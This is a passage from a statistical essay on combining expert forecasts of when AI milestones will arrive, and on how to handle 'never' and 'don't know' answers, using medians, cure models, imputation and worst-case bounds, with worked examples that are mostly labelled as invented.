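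Two invented experts show the difference. A is sure that the event will happen eventually, and B gives it a 40% chance.

| Probability that the event has happened by | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Expert B | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 40% |

Asked for the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, A says 2050 and B says "never". If B's answer is left out, the median is 2050, which is just A's forecast. But B does have a view about timing. B gives the event a 40% chance of ever happening, and half of that 40% falls before 2100, so B's median date, given that the event happens, is 2100. A is certain that the event will happen, so A's median date is still 2050, and the midpoint of the two is 2075. If the analyst averages the experts' probabilities instead, the combined forecast, given that the event happens,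 reaches 50% in 2060. A gives a 60% chance by that year and B gives 10%, and (60% + 10%) / (100% + 40%) = 50%.

In this example the median of dated answers is too early to serve as a date if ever, but it can also be too late. Suppose two experts each give the event a 30% chance of happening before 2060, a 50% chance before 2090 and a 60% chance of ever happening. Both answer 2090 to the 50% question, so the median of dated answers is 2090. Their date if ever is 2060, because the chance of the event happening before then is half of 60%. Experts who give a year can also doubt that the event will ever happen, and this doubt makes their 50% dates later.

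When "never" answers are left out, the median year can differ from the median of forecasts that assume the event will happen. The two medians are certain to agree only if everyone who gives a year is sure that the event will happen and everyone who says "never" gives it no chance, though they can also agree by coincidence. Müller and Bostrom did not ask people to assume that research on HLMI would succeed, so their 2040 is not a forecast of when HLMI will arrive if it ever does.

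### Do people abstain where they know least?

The case for leaving out "don't know" is stronger. If people decline to answer mostly when they know little, the remaining answers are better informed than a full set would have been, so the combined forecast may be more accurate.

Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and Steyvers published the best-known test of this idea in "Making a Wiser Crowd" (2018), which Bennett (2020) reprints in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*. They recruited 166 people online to answer two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether North America or Asia is the larger continent. Half of the participants saw 100 fairly easy questions and half saw 100 hard ones. Everyone rated the difficulty of all 100 and then answered 25. One group chose which 25, and the other had them assigned at random. A second experiment, with 118 new people and the easy questions, added a group who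 could answer as many or as few as they liked.

The table gives how often each crowd's majority answer was right and the share of its individual answers that were right, averaged over the questions. A tied vote or a question that nobody answered counted as half right on the majority measure.

| | Assigned 25 | Chose 25 | Chose any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, easy: majority right | 73.0% | 82.5% | – |
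| Experiment 1, easy: average share right | 67.4% | 79.1% | – |
| Experiment 1, hard: majority right | 46.0% | 58.5% | – |
| Experiment 1, hard: average share right | 49.5% | 56.9% | – |
| Experiment 2, easy: majority right | 78.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Experiment 2, easy: average share right | 68.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% |

In the first experiment, the crowds who chose their questions did better on every measure. The second experiment only partly repeated this. People who chose 25 questions did not clearly beat those who were assigned 25, and their majority answers were slightly worse. People with a completely free choice answered 44 questions on average and had a clearly higher share of right answers, but on the majority measure the data supported no real difference between them and the assigned group.

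Bennett and colleagues also ran an analysis closer to what a survey analyst does, removing answers after everyone had responded. They took the people in the first experiment who could not choose which questions to answer, and kept an answer only if the person had rated that question as easy. The resulting crowds were smaller but had a higher share of right answers than the full crowd.

Later chapters of the dissertation describe a test in which Bennett mixed six questions that had no correct answer into a set of 94 ordinary ones and let people skip any of them. Crowds of people who had skipped all six were more accurate on the ordinary questions, despite having fewer members. A willingness to say "don't know" can therefore be a sign of good judgement. This is a reason to leave out only the question an expert declined and keep their other answers, since someone who won't say when AI will be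 conscious may still give useful forecasts about coding.

Experiments in a different setting also support letting people abstain. *Opting out in computer-supported sequential collaboration* (Mayer, Heck and Kimmerle, 2025) studied people who correct one another's estimates in turn, as editors do on Wikipedia. Judgements were more accurate when people could leave the previous estimate alone than when they had to supply their own. *Opting-out and forced answering in sequential collaboration and independent judgments* (Mayer and Heck, 2022) is the plan for one such experiment, in which people place 57 cities on maps. Anyone who opts out keeps the previous person's location, so the missing judgement is filled in, not left out. These experiments don't show that deletion is the best way to handle an abstention.

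### From trivia to forecasts decades ahead

Forecasting tournaments are more like AI surveys, because nobody knows the answers when people choose which questions to forecast. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) found that good forecasters tend to choose more questions than bad ones. This suggests that missing forecasts come disproportionately from weaker forecasters, which mildly supports leaving those forecasts out.

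Bennett's own tournament data are less encouraging. In a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, Bennett's team had about 600 paid forecasters a week predicting geopolitical events. For the first seven weeks, they could choose any open question. More than half of their forecasts went to a quarter of the questions, and some of the others had as few as five forecasters after a week. From the eighth week, forecasters who wanted a new question had to pick from the ten least popular.

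The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. The team's combined forecasts scored 0.389 with free choice, against 0.349 for a comparison group that IARPA ran, and 0.319 with restricted choice, against 0.345 for the comparison group. If anything, the team did better when its members had less freedom. But the two periods involved different questions, and in Bennett's statistical test the data were almost equally compatible with an effect and with no effect.

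Bennett suggests that the trivia result might not carry over because forecasters in the tournament researched a question after choosing it, so what they knew beforehand may have been a poor guide to how well they would do. More generally, letting people choose helps only if they can tell what they know from what they don't. Bennett and colleagues expected smaller benefits where people judge this badly, and possible harm where the more confident people are more often wrong.

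Nobody can yet check whether AI experts are good at judging how much they know about events decades away. People learn how far to trust their knowledge of geography from years of being right and wrong about it, but no one has had such practice in predicting when the first conscious machine will appear. Someone who feels able to name a year may know more than a colleague who declines, or may just be bolder or more committed to one theory. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group keenest to respond also had the earliest median 50% date. Its members had attended conferences on building general AI, two of which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so their eagerness may not have come from better knowledge of the date.

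The experiments also measured only accuracy. Many surveys are meant to describe what experts think, and a "don't know" is part of that description. If 60% of a field gives no date, the median from the other 40% can be the best available forecast and still describe the field poorly. None of this supports deleting "never", because a person who ticks that box has answered the question.

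## Counting "never" as a date at infinity

An analyst can keep a "never" answer by placing it after every date that anyone gave. The date of the event, T, may then also take the value infinity, which means the event does not happen. If an expert's curve F(t) levels off at a ceiling L below 100%, the remaining 1 − L is the probability that T is infinite.

A "never" means only that F(t) stays below the level named in the question, so one person can give a year at 50% and "never" at 90%. A survey that asks about 10%, 50% and 90% therefore puts limits on each expert's ceiling:

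| Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | Probability that the event ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a year | a year | a year | 90% to 100% |
| a year | a year | never | 50% to 90% |
| a year | never | never | 10% to 50% |
| never | never | never | 0% to 10% |

"Never" answers should therefore become more common as the probability level rises, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

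Keeping the "never" answers also prevents the impossible result in the three-person panel above, where the median 90% date came ten years before the median 50% date. Each expert's 90% date is no earlier than their 50% date, and infinity is later than any date, so the median at 90% can't be earlier than the median at 50%. In that panel, the median answer at 90% is "never", because two of the three experts gave that answer.

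### How far the median moves

Suppose that a share q of respondents say "never" and the rest give a year, with any "don't know" answers set aside. Let H(t) be the share of the *dated* answers that fall in year t or earlier. The share of *all* answers that do so is smaller, because the "never" answers add to the total but don't fall before any year:

share of all answers at or before t = (1 − q) × H(t)

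The median over everyone is the year in which this share reaches one half, which happens when

H(t) = 1 / [2(1 − q)]

So the median over everyone is a later quantile of the dated answers. (The 60% quantile, for example, is the year by which 60% of the dated answers have fallen, and the median is the 50% quantile.)

In the panel of eleven, two of the nine experts who gave a forecast said "never", so q is 2/9 and the formula gives 9/14, or 64%. The first four of the seven dates are 57% of the dates and the first five are 71%, so the median is the fifth date, 2050. Leaving out the "never" answers gives a median of 2045.

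The shift in years depends on how widely the dates are spread. The last column below is for an invented survey in which the dated answers follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The median answer is 25 years from now, and the middle half of the answers are between 13 and 49 years.

| Share saying "never" | Quantile of the dated answers | Median over everyone, years from now |
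|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25 |
| 10% | 56% | 29 |
| 20% | 63% | 34 |
| 30% | 71% | 44 |
| 40% | 83% | 66 |
| 45% | 91% | 95 |
| 50% | 100% | none |

The first few "never" answers make little difference to the median. Increasing their share from zero to 10% adds four years, while increasing it from 40% to 45% adds 29, because by then the median depends on the few experts with the latest dates. When close to half the panel says "never", a handful of people can therefore move the median by decades.

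The table also shows that if the share of "never" answers fell from 40% to 20% between two surveys while the dated answers stayed the same, the median of all answers would drop from 66 years to 34. An analyst who deleted the "never" answers would report a median of 25 years both times and conclude that opinion had not changed.

If a study leaves out "never" answers but publishes how many there were and enough quantiles of the dated answers, readers can use the formula to find the median with the "never" answers included, without the raw data.

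Once q reaches one half, there is no finite median. If exactly half of the answers are "never", the two middle answers are the latest date and a "never", and no year lies halfway between them. If more than half are "never", the median is "never", and the analyst should report that. Many analysts would enter "never" as a dummy year such as 9999, which can hide the problem. The dummy year sorts correctly, but if the two middle answers are 2100 and 9999, a spreadsheet will average them and return a median of about 6050.

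Any other quantile can be converted in the same way, by dividing it by 1 − q. The upper quartile, which three-quarters of answers do not exceed, becomes the 75% / (1 − q) quantile of the dated answers. It has no finite value once more than a quarter of the panel says "never", so the top of a published range often becomes infinite well before the median does.

### "Never" in RAND's 1964 forecasts

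Experts' "never" answers were already going into medians in the 1960s. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described an early use of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of everyone's replies between rounds. The study ran at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and had six panels, each of which returned an average of 14 or 15 forms a round. For most events the experts gave, directly or through probabilities for a series of periods, the year by which the event was 50% likely. These are some of the results:

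| Event | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ballistic transport | 1985 | 2000 | never |
| Brain linked directly to a computer (automation panel) | 1985 | 2010 | 2600 |
| Brain linked directly to a computer (science panel) | 1990 | 2020 | never |
| Control of gravity | 2030 | 2063 | never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 1997 | 2600 | never |
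| Military force on the Moon | 1999 | never | never |
| Strategic fleet in orbit around the Sun | 2500 | never | never |

Gordon and Helmer clearly ranked "never" as the latest possible answer rather than dropping it. An upper quartile of "never" means that at least about a quarter of the panel, or roughly four people, gave that answer. The scale on a chart comparing the spread of forecasts for different weapons ends in a mark labelled "Infinite". The time axis of their main charts ends at "3000 or Never", so readers of those charts can't distinguish a very late date from "never".

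Deleting the "never" answers would have changed the space panel's median forecast for a military force on the Moon from "never" to 1999 or earlier. A quarter of the panel thought such a force at least 50% likely by 1999, and at least half said "never". That quarter therefore made up at least half of the dated answers, which puts the median of those answers at 1999 or earlier.

The study defines its dates in two slightly inconsistent ways. Gordon and Helmer call them "break-even" dates, meaning that the event is as likely to happen before the date as after it. Taken literally, this definition considers only the cases in which the event happens, so an expert who gave gravity control a 40% chance of ever happening would still have a break-even date. But the questionnaires asked when the probability would reach 50%, and this expert's correct answer to that is "never". The two definitions agree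 only for people who are sure that the event will happen.

The published medians leave out some of the strongest doubts. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, but Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 of them because most of the panel's members considered them infeasible, ineffective or both. A list shortened this way will have fewer "never" answers than the experts would have given to the full list.

Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident the event would have happened. For events with a median 50% date no later than 2000, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. Gordon and Helmer did not make this comparison for later events, for which an expert is most likely to give a year at 50% and "never" at 90%.

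### Why the mean fails

A median depends only on the order of the answers, so an analyst can put "never" anywhere beyond the last date and get the same result. A mean needs an actual number for each answer. For the nine experts in the panel who gave a year or said "never", the two statistics behave like this:

| Treatment of the two "never" answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2053 | 2045 |
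| Counted as 2100 | 2063 | 2050 |
| Counted as 5000 | 2708 | 2050 |
| Counted as infinity | none | 2050 |

An analyst could plausibly choose 2100, the latest date that anyone on the panel gave, or 5000, the last year that respondents could choose in Müller and Bostrom's survey. But each century added to the dummy year for the two "never" answers raises the mean by 22 years, so the mean mostly reflects the analyst's choice. Infinity is the only value that matches what the two experts said, but it makes the sum infinite, so there is no mean date.

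An analyst who wants a single date for all nine has to use the median or some other quantile.

### Averaging the probabilities

The mean of probabilities avoids this problem because it averages percentages, and no percentage is infinite. If the experts' curves level off at L₁ to Lₙ, the combined curve levels off at the average of these ceilings:

L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

The combined probability at infinity is 1 − L̄. If L̄ is above 50%, the median is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. If L̄ is below 50%, the median is "never". The combined date if ever is the year in which the curve reaches L̄ / 2, half its upper limit. This date exists as long as at least one expert gives the event a nonzero probability of ever happening.

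Three invented experts show the calculation:

| Probability that the event has happened by | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Expert B | 20% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Expert C | 0% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean of the three | 20% | 35% | 44% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The combined curve levels off at 70%, so the group gives a 30% probability that the event never happens. The curve reaches 50% in 2070 and 35%, half of its ceiling, in 2050. The 2050 date assumes that the event happens, so a headline such as "experts expect it by 2050" would be badly misleading without the words "if it happens at all". The median expert's date is 2060, because A reaches 50% before 2050, B in 2060 and C never.

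The median across experts and the mean of probabilities can also disagree about whether there is a date at all. Suppose four of ten experts are certain that the event will never happen, and the other six each give it a 70% chance of happening eventually. Those six can each name a 50% date, so the median across experts is a year. But the average probability that the event ever happens is only 42%, so the combined curve never reaches 50%. The disagreement is reversed if four experts are certain that the event will happen and six give it a 45% chance. Those six answer "never" to the 50% question, so the median across experts is "never", but the average probability is 67% and the combined curve does reach 50%.

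Both results are valid. They differ because only the mean of probabilities depends on how far each expert's probability is from 50%. Calculating that mean requires the highest probability each expert would ever give, but a "never" at the 50% level only means that this probability is below 50%.

### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have worked with probabilities at infinity since the middle of the twentieth century. Survival analysis is the study of how long something takes to happen, such as a cancer returning after treatment. Some patients have not relapsed when a study ends. Statisticians call these cases *censored*, because they know only that any relapse would come after the last check-up. Some of these patients will never relapse, and statisticians call them *cured*. Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) explain in *Cure models in survival analysis* that a cured patient's relapse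 date counts as infinite. The same idea applies to unemployed people who never find another job and to machines that never break down.

The usual way to describe such a group is the mixture cure model, which goes back to Boag (1949) and to Berkson and Gage (1952):

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₀(t)

S(t) is the share of all patients who have not relapsed by time t, π is the cured share, and S₀(t) is the share of uncured patients who have not relapsed by time t. S₀(t) falls to zero over time, so S(t) levels off at π. Boag assumed that relapse times among uncured patients followed a lognormal distribution, while Berkson and Gage used an exponential one, in which the risk of relapse stays constant.

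This is the equation for an expert who doubts that an event will happen, F(t) = p × G(t), written for the probability that the event has not yet happened. The cured share π equals 1 − p, the probability at infinity, and the median relapse time among the uncured is the date if ever. Medical researchers need both figures, because patients want to know whether the disease is likely to come back and doctors need to know when to look for it. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) compares the average survival times of two groups of patients using only the uncured, since an average that included infinite times would be infinite.

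Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate the model with 286 breast cancer patients and the time until their cancer spread to a distant part of the body. The curve showing the share of patients without a distant spread falls to about 60% and then stays flat for about 2,770 days, or seven and a half years. Of the 179 patients whose cancer had not spread when last seen, 88% were last seen after the last recorded spread. Together with medical evidence that some patients are cured, these results make it reasonable to treat the 60% as an estimate of π.

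Ignoring the cured patients distorts the rest of the analysis. Amico and Van Keilegom simulated 250 datasets in which about a third of the people were cured, and fitted both a cure model and a standard survival model that doesn't allow for cure. The standard model overestimated the baseline survival curve and gave inaccurate estimates of how strongly personal characteristics affected the timing. Similarly, when an analyst codes "never" as 2100 and then asks how soon the event will come if it comes at all, people who doubt that it will happen are counted as people who expect it late.

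The cured share is hard to estimate from a short study, because a patient who is cured and one who will relapse next year look the same today. Suppose that doctors follow some patients for ten years, and that 20% relapse within five years and 32% within ten. Two quite different curves fit these figures:

- half of the patients are cured: relapses by year t = 50% × (1 − 0.6^(t/5))
- nobody is cured: relapses by year t = 1 − exp[−0.223 × (t/5)^0.79]

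| Share relapsed by | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cured | 9% | 20% | 32% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody cured | 10% | 20% | 32% | 55% | 75% | 100% |

The two curves stay within about one percentage point of each other for the first ten years. A study of 286 patients could not tell them apart, because the standard error of its ten-year figure would be nearly three points. By year 50 they are 25 points apart. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) calls such cases "observationally indistinguishable" when follow-up is too short, and recommends checking in each study whether it was long enough. Formally, follow-up must last beyond the latest time at which an uncured patient could relapse. Nobody can observe that time directly, so researchers look for a long flat stretch at the end of the curve with many patients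 still under observation.

A fixed-years question creates the same difficulty, because the forecasts stop at its last year just as observation stops on the last day of the medical study. An expert who gives a 40% chance by that year could put the chance of the event ever happening anywhere from 40% to 100%. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes that patients who are still free of the event when observation stops can't be told apart from the cured.

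In a survey, an expert can state the probability that the event will never happen, so the researcher doesn't have to guess it from the shape of a curve. Medical researchers do, because a patient can't report being cured.

### If "never" only means "much later"

Counting "never" as infinity takes the answer too literally when an expert uses it to mean a very distant year, or any time beyond the period they care about. In one round of the RAND study, the science panel saw a minority view that chemical control of hereditary defects "will take longer or occur never", which grouped late and never together as if the difference hardly mattered.

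The median usually doesn't depend on exactly what people meant by "never". In the panel of eleven, it stays at 2050 unless one of the two people who said "never" was thinking of a year before 2050, which is unlikely. The meaning matters more when the median is far away. In the invented survey with 40% "never" answers, the median over everyone was 66 years. If "never" meant only "more than 50 years from now", the true median could lie anywhere between 50 and 66 years. Even the low end of that range is twice the 25 years that deleting the "never" answers would give.

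The probability at infinity is much more sensitive to what people mean by "never". If they mean "around 2500" and an analyst takes them literally, the ceiling of the combined curve will be too low. The date if ever, which is where the curve reaches half its ceiling, will then come out too early.

"Never" can also be a reaction to the wording of a question. The RAND automation panel first considered computers becoming "the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile of its answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked instead about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median became 1995 and the upper quartile 2025. After they explained that "understands" meant being able to answer printed questions, the figures became 1990 and 2000. They credit the clearer wording for the agreement, but doing well on IQ tests is also a much smaller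 achievement than the one in the original question, so the people who had said "never" may not have changed their minds.

### What a planner can do with an infinite median

A median of "never" gives people who have to prepare for the event no date to plan for, and it can hide a substantial minority who expect the event soon. The RAND panel's median for a military force on the Moon was "never", but a quarter of its members thought there was at least a 50% chance of one within 35 years.

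The median can hide how many experts answered "never", whether the analyst counts those answers as infinity or deletes them. Suppose 51 of the 100 experts on one panel say "never", as do 95 of the 100 on another, and the remaining experts on each panel give dates with a median of 2035. Both panels have a median of "never" if the analyst counts "never" as infinity, and 2035 if the analyst deletes it. Neither method distinguishes a field that is almost evenly split from one in which nearly everybody rejects the idea.

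Publishing the share of "never" answers next to the median distinguishes the two panels, and so does publishing an earlier quantile. The lower quartile, with "never" counted as infinity, is about 2035 in the first panel and "never" in the second. A planner worried about being caught unprepared will often find the lower quartile, or the probability of the event within the next 20 years, more useful than the median.

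The "date if ever" is useful for a narrower purpose. A government deciding how quickly it would have to write new laws if the event happened can reasonably ignore the cases in which it doesn't. But to decide how much to spend on those laws, the government needs the probability that they will be needed at all, which the date if ever doesn't include.

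## Filling in missing forecasts, and bounding what they could be

If "never" is treated as an infinitely late date, nine of the eleven experts' answers can be ranked, and their median is 2050. The other two experts said "don't know", which still can't be ranked. An analyst can guess what those two would have answered, or calculate how far their answers could move the median.

### One guess for each gap

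The quickest way to fill in a missing forecast is to use the median of the other answers, which in the panel means entering 2050 for each of the two experts who gave no estimate. This gives the same median as leaving them out, but it makes the panel look more in agreement than it was. The middle half of the answers narrows from 2040–2100 to about 2042–2085. The share who expect the event by 2050 rises from 56% to 64%, because the two experts are now counted as forecasting 2050.

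If the answers are probabilities and the analyst fills in a share d of them with the mean, the damage is easy to calculate. The new values add people but no disagreement, so in a large sample

apparent standard deviation = √(1 − d) × standard deviation of the given answers

apparent standard error of the mean = (1 − d) × correct standard error

With a fifth of the answers missing, the spread comes out 11% too small and the margin of error 20% too small.

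A second option is to use the person's own earlier forecast, if they answered the same question in a previous survey. This assumes that they have not changed their mind since. It keeps the differences between people, and can exaggerate them by mixing old views with new ones, but it understates how much the panel's views have changed. If every member moves their date ten years earlier and 40% fail to reply, the average recorded shift is only six years.

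An analyst can also use regression. Suppose nearly everyone says when AI will write a bestselling novel, but many skip the question on conscious AI. The analyst estimates how the two dates are related among people who answered both questions, then uses that relationship to predict the missing dates. This assumes that the answers are missing at random given the novel date, so that the relationship is the same among people who skipped the question.

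Predicted dates lie exactly on the regression line, without the scatter of real answers, so the two questions will look more closely related than they are. If the correlation between the questions is 0.6, the predicted dates have only 60% of the spread of real ones. A regression on dates also can't predict "never", so it gives a year to people who might have said the event would never happen.

### Several random fillings

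Multiple imputation keeps the scatter. The analyst fills each gap with a random draw from the answers that person might plausibly have given, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) describes this as drawing repeatedly from the conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the missing answer given what the analyst knows about the person. The final estimate is the average of the M results. Rubin's formula for its variance is

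T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where W is the average squared standard error within the filled-in datasets and B is the variance between their results. B measures the uncertainty that the gaps add, which a single filling hides.

Suppose that 80 of 100 experts give a probability, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Filling the 20 gaps with the mean gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Multiple imputation instead fills the gaps many times with random draws, which have to allow for the uncertainty in the 80 experts' own average. With a large number of fillings, W is 6.25 and B is about 1.56, so T is 7.81 and the standard error is 2.8 points. Leaving out the 20 experts also gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Multiple imputation only improves on this if those experts' other answers help to predict the missing one.

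In the panel of eleven, nothing else is known about the two experts with missing forecasts, so the simplest method is to draw each of their answers at random from the other nine, including the two "never" answers. The median is 2050 in 60% of the filled-in panels, 2045 in 20% and 2070 in 20%.

*A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (2026) explains how to test a filling method. The analyst deletes some known answers, uses the method to fill each one several times, and compares the draws with the truth. One suitable measure is the energy score, which is the average distance between the draws and the true answer, minus half the average distance between the draws themselves. Suppose the deleted answers are 2040 and 2080 in equal numbers. A method that always enters 2060 scores 20, while one that draws 2040 or 2080 at random scores 10, which is better because lower scores are better. The constant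 2060 would score better on squared error, even though nobody gave that date.

Such a test uses only people who answered, so it can't show whether those who said "don't know" would have answered differently from them. Multiple imputation therefore gives a valid margin of error only if its assumption about the people who said "don't know" is right.

### What forecasting tournaments fill in

Tournaments must handle gaps because forecasters join questions late and forget to update. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, describe the scoring for the Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Each forecaster gets a Brier score for every day a question is open, based on their most recent forecast. For the days before their first forecast, they get the median score of those who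 had already forecast.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. The median daily score is 0.20 for the first 60 days, and then a newcomer forecasts 90%, which scores 0.01 a day. With the median filled in for the days they missed, the newcomer averages 60% × 0.20 + 40% × 0.01 = 0.124. Without the filled-in days, the average would be 0.01, and forecasters would do best by waiting until the answer was nearly obvious. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports the same two rules for a system that combined human and machine forecasts.

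Carrying a forecast forward assumes that a forecaster who doesn't update still agrees with their old number. Sometimes they do. In the Good Judgment data, forecasters attached the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" to more than 37,000 forecasts. But carrying forward treats someone who has forgotten the question the same as someone who checked the news and saw no reason to change.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares AI models with human forecasters, fills in forecasts for a different reason. Every model must answer every question so that the scores are comparable. If a model skips a question taken from a prediction market, it gets the market's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues admit that this may look generous, but without it, models that copied the market's figure would have an advantage. On questions built from datasets, such as whether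 protests in a country will increase, the organisers enter 50% for a missing forecast, using it to mean "don't know".

All of these rules exist to make scores fair. They provide little information about what the absent forecaster believed. A survey about distant events also can't use the rule that fills in scores, because there are no scores yet.

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) filled in missing forecasts so they could combine human predictions of US COVID-19 cases and deaths with those of computer models. Over six monthly surveys in 2021, the average human forecaster was missing 71% of their forecasts, compared with 34% for the average model. Keeping only forecasters with complete records would have excluded most of the people, so they tried five ways of filling the gaps, ranging from means and medians to regressions, all using other forecasts of the same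 quantity.

For cases, the best version with filled-in forecasts was more accurate than the computer models alone, and the difference was statistically significant. Keeping only complete records gave an improvement less than half as large, which was not significant. For deaths, adding people's forecasts mostly made no difference or reduced accuracy. With so many versions tried on six surveys, one significant result is weak evidence, and McAndrew and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating.

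They also point out that their methods often filled the gaps for a given question with similar values. This pulls the group towards its centre, which can make a combined forecast more accurate, but the filled-in values are no use for describing how much people disagree. If an analyst filled in 71% of a panel's probabilities with the mean, the apparent standard error would be 29% of the correct one.

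### Experts who come and go

The members of a repeated survey change over time. In *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (2008, published in a journal in 2009), Capistrán and Timmermann studied this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks US economists for forecasts every quarter. They separated members who took part at least 75% of the time from the rest, and used the inflation forecasts to estimate how often people in each group entered and left the survey.

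| | Frequent forecasters | Infrequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Took part this quarter: chance of taking part next quarter | 84% | 69% |
| Absent this quarter: chance of taking part next quarter | 41% | 3% |

In their simulations, Capistrán and Timmermann made 40% of the pool frequent forecasters. About a third of the pool answers in a typical simulated quarter, and roughly 84% of those who answer are frequent forecasters.

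One of Capistrán and Timmermann's methods fills the gap when a forecaster leaves and later returns. They assume that each person's forecasts equal a level that drifts randomly from quarter to quarter, plus some noise. An algorithm estimates the size of the drift and the noise, then fills the gap with the level that best fits that person's other forecasts. They then used the completed panel to decide how much weight to give each forecaster.

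In simulations with 20 forecasters, this was modestly more accurate than a plain average of whoever had answered in six of seven set-ups. But on real forecasts of 14 economic variables, the plain average did better. It uses every available forecast and has no weights to estimate. The only methods that improved on it with any consistency needed a record of past outcomes, for example to correct the average for its usual bias, and nobody has such a record for the arrival of human-level AI.

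Capistrán and Timmermann also checked whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave. People with a long history in the survey tended to stay, but past accuracy predicted departure for only a few variables, and for those, the more accurate forecasters were often more likely to leave. So an analyst can't assume that the people who drop out of a panel were its worst forecasters.

Changing membership can also produce a false trend. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, warn that a series of group averages mixes up changes of mind with changes in who replied. An invented panel of five shows how misleading this can be:

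| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2035 | 2040 |
| Expert B | 2040 | 2045 |
| Expert C | 2050 | 2055 |
| Expert D | 2070 | no reply |
| Expert E | 2090 | no reply |
| Median of those who replied | 2050 | 2045 |
| Median of A, B and C | 2040 | 2045 |

The published median moves five years earlier, even though everyone who replied twice moved five years later. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters. If an analyst needs a single series, they suggest a sub-panel whose members stay the same, as in the last row of the table. That row measures the change correctly, but only for the people who stayed.

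AI surveys usually draw a new group each time. Between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues expanded from two publication venues to six, and the forecasts for HLMI moved much earlier. They found that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published in the two original venues held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the added venues probably don't explain the change. But this comparison doesn't control for changes in who publishes in those two venues, and many of the researchers who published there in 2022 may not have done so a year earlier.

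### Worst-case bounds for a median

Every method so far needs an assumption about the missing answers. Manski, who also worked on the dementia study, is known for first working out what can be concluded from the given answers alone.

Let d be the share of answers that are missing, and let H(t) now be the share of the *given* answers, with "never" at infinity, that fall in year t or earlier. Let U(t) be the same share among the missing answers. Then

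share of everyone at or before t = (1 − d) × H(t) + d × U(t)

Nobody knows U(t), but it must lie between 0 and 1. The median comes earliest if all the missing answers are very early, so that U(t) = 1. Setting the total to one half gives

H(t) = (1/2 − d) / (1 − d)

The median comes latest if all the missing answers are "never". The earlier formula for "never" answers then applies, with d in place of q:

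H(t) = 1 / [2(1 − d)]

The true median therefore lies between these two quantiles of the given answers. If 20% are missing, it lies between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles.

In the panel of eleven, d is 2/11. If both missing experts expect the event before 2030, the median, which is the sixth of the eleven answers, is 2045. If both would say "never", it is 2070. The median therefore lies between 2045 and 2070, which were also the earliest and latest medians from the random fillings. Multiple imputation also estimates how likely each of these dates is, but only by assuming that the two experts resemble the other nine.

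The next table uses the invented survey from the discussion of "never", in which the median of the given answers was 25 years away.

| Share missing | Quantiles of the given answers | Bounds on the median, years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% to 53% | 23 to 27 |
| 10% | 44% to 56% | 22 to 29 |
| 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 18 to 34 |
| 30% | 29% to 71% | 14 to 44 |
| 40% | 17% to 83% | 10 to 66 |
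| 50% or more | all | none |

Once half the answers are missing, the median could be anywhere from tomorrow to "never", depending on what the missing answers would have been. A larger survey reduces the margin of error but doesn't narrow these worst-case bounds, which depend only on the share of experts who don't answer. If that share stays the same, the bounds are as wide for 10,000 experts as for 100.

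The analyst can narrow the bounds by making the modest assumption that people who say "don't know" are, as a group, at least as sceptical as those who answer. The median of the given answers then becomes the lower bound, which narrows the panel's range to 2050 to 2070. Readers who find the assumption too strong can keep 2045 as the lower bound.

The bounds are useful for skipped questions in the 2023 survey because few people skipped any one question. Grace and colleagues report that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher could be fully automated, got answers from 90.3%, so the median for everyone who saw it lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the given answers. They also discarded about 1,350 of 17,793 answers to the timing questions (7.6%), mostly because the probabilities fell over time or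 the answers were incomplete, and these discarded answers count as missing too.

The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, makes a similar calculation for the questions on human extinction. It supposes that the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out before the end, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question. The true medians would then be at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the given answers (the formula gives 47.4 and 44.6). Both medians would still be 5%.

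### The 85% who did not take part

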